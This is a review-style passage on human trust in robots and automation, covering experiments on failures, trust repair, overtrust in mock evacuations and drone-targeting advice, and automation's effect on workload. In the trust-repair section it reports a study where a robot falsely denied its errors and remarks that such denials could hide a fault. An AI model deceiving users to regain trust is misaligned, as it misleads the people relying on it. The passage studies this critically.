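Later failures seem to reduce trust less than the first. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) asked 54 people to solve six tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fill an outline, with a real one-armed robot. They had it fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing, misplacing a piece or failing to grip one. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. It then changed little over the next two failures, as the Beta model would predict.

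Trust never differed significantly between participants who saw the same failure three times and those who saw three different ones, even though a robot that always fails in the same way is easier to predict and so might be easier to forgive. The varied failures did make the robot seem less intelligent after the second failure, but this difference had disappeared by the third. Only 18 people saw the same failure repeatedly, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

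### Warning people in advance

Experiments with simulated automated cars measured trust before, during and after a malfunction. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway and overtook other vehicles by itself. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre. Among those whose car worked throughout, average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7. For the rest, the car signalled a malfunction halfway through, slowed and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 but returned to 5.7 after the next successful manoeuvre, and by the last manoeuvre the two groups' trust did not differ significantly.

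Requests to take over had a similar effect, even though they are part of the car's design, not faults. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. It fell again after a second request near the end of the drive and had not recovered by the last measurement, but people had little experience of the automation between that request and the measurement.

The second experiment, with 47 participants, tested whether a warning helps. The researchers told about half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and that the car would then stop safely. This group also rehearsed such a stop. When the malfunction came, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 among the people who had not been warned, and then recovered. Among those who had been warned, it fell only from 5.8 to 5.7. The warning had not noticeably lowered their trust beforehand.

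Rehearsal alone probably doesn't explain the result. Everyone in the first experiment had also practised with a malfunction, without learning its cause, and trust still dipped when it happened again. Knowing the cause may have helped, because a driver who knows about white lorries can be wary near them and relaxed elsewhere. The evidence is thin, however. Only 11 uninformed and 12 informed people experienced the malfunction in the main drive, and the researchers tested for a dip in each group separately but didn't compare the size of the dips. The malfunction was also harmless, and the drive took place in a simulator, where nobody could be hurt.

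### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Designers can also have a robot try to win back trust after it has failed. Researchers call this trust repair and have mostly studied four strategies. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), an apology is supposed to work by encouraging forgiveness, an explanation by giving people information, a denial by moving the blame elsewhere, and a promise by changing what people expect from the robot in future.

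Experiments on single strategies for repairing trust have produced conflicting results. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) reviewed earlier experiments on apologies and found that apologies repaired trust in three and did not in three others. Results also conflict on what the robot should blame. An apology in which the robot blames itself works better than a denial in the experiments reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), and a denial can be worse than silence. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed something outside the robot.

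Real robots fail more than once, so the same two researchers at the University of Michigan tested repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then used one of the four strategies. After three mistakes, none of the strategies had fully restored how trustworthy people found the robot, according to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information press release about the experiment.

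In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) ran a larger experiment to test whether the kind of mind people think a robot has affects how well it can regain their trust after an error. They recruited 400 people online and divided them into five groups of 80. In a virtual warehouse, a robot picked ten boxes and each participant checked the serial numbers. In four groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. After each error it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. In the fifth group it made no errors. Participants had already rated how far they thought the robot could have feelings and how far it could have intentions.

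Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could feel. For each extra point on the scale of perceived feelings, the change in trust after an error was 0.44 points more favourable if the robot had apologised. The figure was 0.32 for denials and nearly zero for promises. Ratings of the robot's intentions made no detectable difference.

The evidence is stronger for apologies than for denials. Even when the robot stayed silent, people who credited it with feelings tended to be a little more forgiving (0.15 points, which could be chance). The figure for apologies differed significantly from this, but the one for denials did not. The researchers measured people's beliefs about the robot's mind without changing them, so something else about the people who credited it with feelings may have made them receptive to an apology. The experiment therefore doesn't show that making a robot seem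 more sensitive would make its apologies work.

Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which trust fell further when a robot broke its promise than when a robot that had said nothing failed again. A designer who cannot be confident that the fault is fixed would therefore do better not to have the robot promise improvement.

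The best estimate of how well trust repair works overall comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, which pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 people, that compared repair with doing nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood told Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, that the effect was statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

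Some newer experiments look more encouraging. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust in the brick-delivery task and 38% in the brick-counting task. These percentages do not show how much trust would have returned if the robot had said nothing. Most of the recovery was in questionnaire items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly.

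In the tangram experiment, the robot either ignored its failure, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or apologised and named the fault. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also corrected the error. After these two kinds of failure, both apologies led to higher trust than ignoring the failure did. Neither apology made a significant difference after a freeze, which had ended by itself.

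Trust is harder to repair when the robot appears to have acted deliberately. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error restored people's belief in a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but explaining a choice restored only their belief in the partner's ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) tested repeated violations, including moral ones, online and found that compensating people worked better than the other repair strategies. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, and that people with a trusting disposition responded better to apologies.

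### Does repair improve calibration?

Almost all of these experiments count a repair as successful if trust goes up, but whether trust should go up depends on the robot. Esterwood argues that a robot that learns from its mistakes may never get the chance to show it, because people have already given up on it. Robert adds that workers who avoid such a robot may perform worse and could even lose their jobs. The Beta model supports this argument up to a point. If failures weigh more than successes, people can end up trusting a robot less than its record warrants, and a repair that raises their trust would then bring it closer to the warranted level.

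Trust repair is also justified when the machine has improved since it failed. If the manufacturer had fixed SWORDS, telling the soldiers so would have raised their trust for a good reason.

One objection to trust repair is that words do not make a robot work better. Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective repair can lead people to trust a robot that they should not. Their warehouse robot made an error on every third box regardless of what it said, so any trust that its words restored did not reflect better performance. When it denied an error, it falsely said that it had picked the correct box. If false denials can restore the trust of people who think that a robot has feelings, a designer could use them to hide a fault.

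Explanations are the most defensible of the four strategies, because a true one tells people when the failure is likely to happen again. But people may respond more to the courtesy of an explanation than to its content. A robot that can find and fix its own faults deserves more trust than one that only suspects something is wrong, yet in the tangram experiment, trust after a vague admission did not differ significantly from trust after an exact diagnosis, even when the robot then corrected its mistake. With 54 participants, this does not prove that people ignore the difference.

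Simulated trust can behave very differently from human trust. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) programmed virtual workers whose trust rose and fell according to fixed rules. Average trust was highest, at 73.2, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust, 38.2. Losses of trust also did not build up over time as expected, which Kalluri attributes to repair mechanisms that were always active. No people took part, so these results show only what the programmed rules imply, and the model reproduced only four of the eight correlations that Kalluri had taken from research on people.

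An experiment with human participants could test whether trust repair improves calibration or only raises trust. Some robots would improve after an error and others would not. All would offer either the same apology or their own honest explanation. If repair helps calibration, people should rely more on the robots that improved and less on the others. If trust rises equally for both groups of robots, the repair has only made people more willing to use a robot that may fail again.

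## Why do people follow a robot that is wrong?

People usually trust a robot less after it fails, but they may still do what it tells them. The best-known example is a mock fire that Paul Robinette and colleagues staged at the Georgia Institute of Technology and described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly minutes earlier. The researchers had expected that half to ignore it.

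### The mock fire

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants, mostly college students, followed a robot to a conference room. They thought they had come to do this, read a magazine article and fill in a survey. The robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. With some participants, it went to the wrong room first and circled twice before going to the right one.

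While each participant read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant could instead have left through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

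Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reports that the researchers recruited 30 people but dropped two for unrelated reasons, and that another two never left the room. The figure of 26 out of 26 therefore covers only people who had already responded to the alarm. Only 13 of them had seen the robot guide badly, so although all 13 followed it, the true rate for such people could be as low as about 75%.

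The researchers then tested other kinds of failure on 16 more people. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. According to Gizmodo, two of the six squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards they would not trust the robot again.

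In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reports that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. By subtraction, nine of the ten people in the other follow-up tests still followed it, including those who heard that it had broken down. These groups are too small to give reliable rates. Two of six people entered the dark room, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

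### Virtual mazes and later alarms

The result surprised the researchers partly because people had behaved differently in a computer simulation. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a guide robot. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or stopped in the wrong place. In one version, a slow exit reduced a $1 bonus. In the other, people had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency.

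Among people who had used the robot in the first maze and seen it fail, 70% chose it again in the money version and 52% in the emergency version. After it succeeded, 83% and 97% chose it again. So about half of the people in the virtual emergency stopped using the robot after one failure, while none of the 26 people in the main mock-fire experiment did. Of the 31 people who chose the failed robot again in the virtual emergency, 13 said they were curious, and others thought it was better than no help or would do better next time.

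The experiments differed in the consequences of the robot's mistakes as well as in realism. In the virtual emergency, the robot's failure had just stopped people from escaping in time, while a detour on the way to a survey was only a minor inconvenience.

Alan Wagner, who worked on both experiments, later repeated part of the physical one with another team. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and about 95% followed the robots' guidance to a more distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the conditions, in which a robot led each person to a room and, when the alarm sounded four minutes later, gestured towards the door. Twelve of the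 14 people followed it.

That robot had made no mistakes, so the result supports only the part of the original finding that people will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit. It doesn't show that they will still follow a robot after it has guided them badly. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his own research, and that robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. An independent repeat of the test with smoke and a faulty guide would add more than another experiment by the same group.

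### Wrong advice without a fire

People also take bad advice from robots when the people are safe and have time to think. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone-warfare task. Participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They completed 12 rounds without learning which answers were right.

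In a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, people changed their answer in 58% of cases when the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 participants, they did so in 67% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, and the online result was worse than guessing. Nobody was at risk, but people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

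In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a care robot tells a user that it is 4 pm and time for their medicine, but the user remembers that it is due at 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time.

The choice depended on what people thought had caused the mismatch. Of those who blamed the user's memory, 87% would have followed the robot, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought somebody else had changed its settings. Wang and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards overtrust, but the video did not show which time was correct, and the participants had no memory of their own to weigh against the robot. The stronger evidence of overtrust is that 16 of the 35 people who blamed the robot would still have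 followed it.

A robot's manner can make up for poor performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search an outdoor area for cubes alongside a robot dog controlled by a hidden researcher. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. It also either followed the students around and danced when they found something, or ignored them. Each student then solved nine reasoning puzzles after seeing the dog's recommended answer to each, which was wrong for five of them.

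Among students whose robot dog had searched badly, those with an attentive dog chose more of its wrong answers than those with an indifferent one. They chose about as many as students whose dog had searched well. The difference between the attentive and indifferent dogs was borderline significant (p = 0.05), but ratings of trust in the dog's ability showed the same pattern much more clearly. One student took the dog's attention as a sign of ability: "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is."

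### Competing explanations

Wagner's own explanation is that people followed the robot in the mock fire because they overestimate what robots know. If he is right, fewer people should follow a robot that says it has no information about the fire. Holbrook and colleagues found some support for his explanation. People who rated their robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, and those who had repeatedly deferred to the robot may have rated it highly to justify doing so.

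In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner ran an online simulation with 480 people. A robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a pointless figure of eight. In the emergency that followed, either one robot led them out or several stationary robots pointed the way. Some people saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table shows how many followed the robots.

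| Guidance in the emergency | Crowd running the other way | Robot had led them directly | Robot had made a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot leads | No | 75% | 60% |
| One robot leads | Yes | 45% | 12% |
| Several robots point | No | 27% | 19% |
| Several robots point | Yes | 2% | 3% |

Without a crowd, the leading robot's earlier detour reduced following by 15 percentage points, which could be due to chance with about 60 people in each group. With a crowd, it reduced following by 33 points. This suggests that people follow a guide they doubt when they have nothing better and abandon it when they see an alternative. But the crowd may also have influenced people through social pressure, regardless of what they thought it knew.

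Time pressure may also make people more likely to follow a robot that is wrong. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust in a hurry. Testing this would require the same robot to give the same directions under different degrees of urgency. In the virtual mazes, fewer people returned to the failed robot in the emergency version than in the money version, which suggests the opposite, although a countdown on a screen may not feel as urgent as a fire. In the drone task, people could take as long as they liked over their first answer and still changed it when the robot disagreed, so people follow wrong advice even without time pressure.

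Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that people in danger may follow a robot because it can share the blame if things go badly, but they did not test the idea. An experimenter could do so by making some participants responsible for leading another person out. If shared blame matters, these participants should be more eager to let the robot decide, unless they are told that they alone will answer for the result, in which case they should be less eager. In the drone task, the robot stressed that the final decision was the participant's, and most people still gave way to it, but the study had no comparison group without that reminder.

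People may also follow out of politeness, either to the robot or to the experimenter who introduced it as their guide. Researchers could test for politeness to the robot by replacing it with an illuminated arrow, which nobody would feel rude ignoring. Holbrook and colleagues made a similar comparison online, and people changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a humanlike robot, 69% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65% with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box. Politeness to something humanlike can therefore explain only a little of the effect in that task, though it may have mattered more with the attentive dog.

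Obedience to the experimenter is harder to rule out. The two people who waited with the robot outside the dark room may have been waiting for instructions. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a planned test in which actors posing as participants ignore the robot. If people follow mainly because they think they are supposed to, seeing others walk away should make them more willing to leave too.

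Participants may also have suspected that the fire was staged. Volunteers who see smoke during an experiment have good reason to think it is part of the experiment, and they would then see no risk in following the robot. Researchers can ask afterwards who believed in the danger and compare how the believers and the sceptics behaved. Disbelief alone does not make everyone follow, since the people in the virtual mazes knew that the danger was unreal and half of them abandoned the failed robot. But people who doubt the danger may follow out of curiosity, which was the most common reason the other half gave for choosing that robot again.

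Wagner argues that simulations need support from experiments with real robots in realistic emergencies, because people behave differently when they are frightened. His group has also tried to make simulations more frightening. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual building in which bystanders collapse in the smoke while a robot leads the participant away from marked exits, though participants still know that they are wearing a headset.

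A simpler possibility is that people do not notice the failure. While choosing failures for the virtual mazes, Robinette and colleagues found that some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others did not realise that a robot had failed when it repeatedly hit a wall. In a pilot for the crowd simulation, only 64% of people rated the robot's guidance as bad after the figure of eight. Some of the 13 people in the mock fire may have thought a detour was no reason to doubt the robot.

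The best-supported explanation is that people believe a robot knows more than they do, which fits the results of the drone task, the effect of the crowd and the mock fire. The other explanations may also contribute, but the mock fire cannot separate their effects because it combined urgency, an official-looking guide and a danger that people may not have believed was real.

### Is it unreasonable to follow?

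These people may have been behaving sensibly. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, and the robot was pointing away from it. Gizmodo notes that they may have assumed the robot was programmed to choose the best exit and was avoiding, for example, a fire near the front door. Half of them had not seen the robot make any mistakes. Following it into a dark, blocked room is harder to defend, but only two of six people did that.

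Simple arithmetic shows when deferring makes sense. Suppose a person and a machine judge independently between two answers. The person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *r*. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is:

r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

When a person and a machine disagree, the machine is more likely to be right if its accuracy, *r*, is greater than the person's, *p*, so a person with no other information should go with the more accurate of the two. The average participant in the laboratory drone task was right 72% of the time. Someone that accurate should change their answer for a machine that is right 90% of the time, because the machine will be right in 78% of their disagreements. If the machine is only guessing, it will be right in 28% of them.

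The participants in the drone task had little chance of discovering that their robot was guessing. It disagreed with them in about six of the 12 rounds, only about two more than a robot that was right 90% of the time would have. Changing their answers was reasonable if they believed the robot was good at the task, but they had no evidence that it was. The robot had no track record and had told them that it could make mistakes.

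Even a good record justifies only limited reliance on a robot. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day they chose between an exciting excursion and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. As the robot kept working, people checked less. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if they had gone on excursions instead of checking. The 21 successes in a row before that could not rule out a failure rate of 13% a day, though such a record may feel like proof of reliability. A driver who stops watching the road after months without an incident also mistakes a good record for proof.

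People do not defer to machines on every subject. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, reports that no participant who had a robot adviser described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may think that computers are good at remembering and recognising things but not at moral judgement. However, what participants wrote may not match how they would act. In the money version of the virtual mazes, many people used a robot they said they did not trust.

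### What has been tried

Telling people that a robot makes mistakes seems to do little. The drone robot described itself as fallible, and the students with the robot dog heard twice that it was still in training and might be wrong. Neither experiment had a comparison group that wasn't warned, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but most people in the drone task still deferred to the robot. People also can't tell from such a warning which advice is wrong.

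Explaining a robot's reasons has also had disappointing results. In half of the care-robot videos, the robot showed its records and explained that somebody had changed the schedule from a family iPad. The share of people who blamed the user's memory fell from 50% to 22%, and the share who thought someone else had altered the robot's information rose from 5% to 35%. But the explanation did not significantly change how many followed the robot. An explanation may need to tell people what to do about the doubt it raises, such as calling a pharmacist before taking the medicine.

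In the pet-feeding experiment, a demonstration of the robot's skills and reports from other users had at most a temporary effect, and people soon relied on their own experience. Letting people see a machine fail during training might therefore work better than telling them about its failures, but one minor failure was not enough in the mock fire.

In the drone task, making a robot less humanlike reduced how often people changed their answers by only about three percentage points. Designers may gain more by removing attentive behaviour from robots that perform badly, since the incompetent dog had more influence when it was attentive. Manor and colleagues instead suggest that attentive behaviour could maintain a worker's trust in a warehouse robot that makes occasional errors. That would help if the worker would otherwise give up on a useful machine, but the same behaviour would also make the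 robot's errors more persuasive.

Forming an independent judgement offers some protection against following a wrong robot. In the laboratory drone task, people who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Everyone had answered before hearing from the robot, so asking people to answer first is not enough. They also need good grounds for their answer, such as a clear view of the target or a medicine label within reach.

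Robinette proposes that robots tell people when not to trust them. In a fire, a malfunctioning guide robot would order people to stop following it. People who obey a robot's directions might well obey that order, but the robot would first have to detect that it was wrong. A robot with an outdated map could lead people to a blocked exit without detecting any fault.

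## Does automation reduce a person's workload?

Automation can free people's attention while it works, but how much it frees depends largely on whether they still have to watch it. Checking a machine's advice takes attention, and so does monitoring the machine for failures.

### Too much and too little to do

Two tasks interfere when together they need more attention than a person has, or when both need the eyes or hands at once. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), a driver who steers by hand must look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds. The driver can hold a conversation but cannot study a map for long. When the demands become too great, the driver starts to miss signs or brake late.

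Too little work can make people bored or drowsy and reduce their vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 research to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. De Winter and colleagues describe a test-track experiment in which eight of 30 people fell asleep while riding in an automated car, although they had been told that its steering might fail and that they would have to step in.

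A person with little to do does not necessarily have a low workload, because staying alert takes effort. Long monitoring tasks can raise people's ratings of workload, stress and frustration even when nothing happens. Performance tends to be best between overload and underload, but the safe range depends on the person and the task, so no single NASA-TLX score defines it.

### What automation leaves to people

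Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor the machine and take over when something unusual happens.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after months of only monitoring may overshoot and then overcorrect, as a novice does. If a reading then looks wrong, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy, and each further correction adds work. Bainbridge argues that someone taking over in an emergency needs more skill and less workload than usual, but automation tends to provide the reverse.

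The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds has no time for this.

Monitoring is also difficult. An alarm can monitor for rare faults better than a person can, but somebody must notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without paying attention to them. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the operator cannot check each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Checking can also cancel out the benefit of automation. In one experiment that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made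 every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Her paper draws mostly on experience and earlier research and does not test how often these problems occur. Her remedies include letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job.

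A newer approach, adaptive automation, moves tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance.

### The lumberjack effect

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should help people while it works and hurt them more when it fails. Christopher Wickens and his co-workers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation).

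The experiments used very different tasks, so the researchers could not treat "high automation" in one as equal to "high automation" in another. They ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving work done by hand rank 0, the lowest level of automation rank 1, and so on. They also ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly.

They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of conditions and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Without ties, the formula is:

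tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For example, an experiment with four conditions has six pairs. If the more automated condition performs better in five pairs and worse in one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means performance always rises with automation, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means no overall direction. The researchers calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

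| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not significantly |

Tau measures how consistently a result changes in one direction, not how much it changes. A slightly slower response can count as much as a crash if both differences are statistically significant.

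The evidence that more automation reduces workload was mixed. Workload fell in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The published p-value for the average is 0.056, which is almost significant, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. The researchers also looked at how well people did a second task, an indirect measure of spare attention. Performance on it tended to improve with automation (+0.29), but five of the eight experiments found no relationship.

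The loss of situation awareness was barely statistically significant. If the loss is real, it could matter, because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness tended to perform better.

### Analysing and choosing

The trade-off looked sharpest where automation chose actions as well as analysing information. For example, one hospital system might only diagnose a patient, while a more automated one also recommends a treatment. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure.

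The proposed explanation is that choosing actions helps people keep track of the situation. The researchers therefore recommended that people who may have to take over from the automation stay partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

The evidence behind the −0.90 figure is limited. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The team also identified this boundary while searching the data for patterns, so new experiments need to test it.

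In one condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets but left the pilot to decide whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. This suggests that keeping the decision helps people stay alert, but it does not show how they cope when the automation fails.

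Leaving the decision to a person may not help if a machine determines what the person looks at. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an experiment in which people looked for potential conflicts between aircraft. Providing a lower degree of automation, which highlighted aircraft, alongside a higher degree could help when only the higher one failed. When the lower one failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to guide their attention.

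### Does the trade-off apply to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex workplaces. Only four of its 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Automation improved routine performance in one of those four, which tested airline pilots, made no difference in two, and worsened it in one. Situation awareness did not change in any of the three that measured it. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured workload or performance after a failure, and it found no effect on either.

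Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that ranking systems by their level of automation helps designers. Several airlines wrote policies based on a strict hierarchy of levels, then dropped them because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

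The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, then tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power plant crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The researchers did not observe the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

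Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The researchers varied how much work a computerised system did to help crews follow procedures. But the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the support system kept working. More help from a working system could well make a stuck valve easier to deal with, but that would not show what happens when the help disappears.

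They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, for which operators had to say which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each group, the experiment could have missed real differences. Operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the critics answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues are right that a stuck valve is not a failure of the automation, but their meta-analysis still had almost no evidence from professionals. Their objection also does not explain why the crews' workload did not fall when the automation was working. A larger experiment in which the support system itself gave a wrong instruction would better test the trade-off.

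### Automation that lets drivers look away

De Winter and colleagues pooled 32 studies in which drivers rated their workload after driving by hand, with adaptive cruise control, or in a highly automated car. Adaptive cruise control (Level 1) leaves the steering to the driver. The researchers counted a car as highly automated if it controlled both speed and steering.

Average workload was 43.5% of the maximum for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% with high automation. High automation reduced workload in all 15 studies that compared it with manual driving. Six of the experiments came from the same two researchers, one of whom also co-wrote the review. Drivers in those six reported workloads of only 11% to 24% with high automation. Without those experiments, the average would be about 27%, still well below manual driving.

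Twelve studies, some of them among the 32, measured how many tasks drivers could complete on a screen in the car. Drivers completed 12% more tasks with adaptive cruise control than when driving by hand, and 161% more with high automation. This difference makes sense because drivers using adaptive cruise control must still correct the steering every few seconds. When the car also steers, they can look at the screen for much longer.

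Drivers can use this freedom to watch the road more closely or to ignore it. Military drivers asked to look out for objects such as barrels and traffic cones spotted 47% of them in an automated convoy and 39% when driving by hand. In a small simulator experiment, drivers instead did other tasks, such as watching a video or reading a map. They noticed 63% of the sheep, police cars and other things that suddenly appeared by the roadside, compared with 77% when driving by hand.

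Most of these studies used simulators, and the driving lasted only about an hour on average, including practice, so the results may not hold for experienced users.

### Automation that drivers must watch

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare manual driving with partial automation (Level 2), which drivers must supervise throughout. About half of the studies took place on real roads.

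The analysis found no significant difference in workload between manual and automated driving. Manual driving was more demanding by an average of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.15. This range makes a large average difference unlikely, but the average combines measures on which manual driving was more demanding with others on which it was less demanding.

Drivers looked away more with partial automation. The difference was moderate, at 0.51 standard deviations, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that unpublished results had inflated it. Glances away are not always dangerous, since a driver may only be checking the instruments. US guidelines for manual driving treat a task as distracting if single glances last more than two seconds or the total time looking away exceeds 12 seconds.

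Drivers also did more side tasks, such as using a phone, but this evidence is weaker. The overall difference was 0.28 standard deviations, with 0.76 in the three simulator samples and a statistically non-significant 0.11 on real roads. There were also signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

### Why the driving results differ

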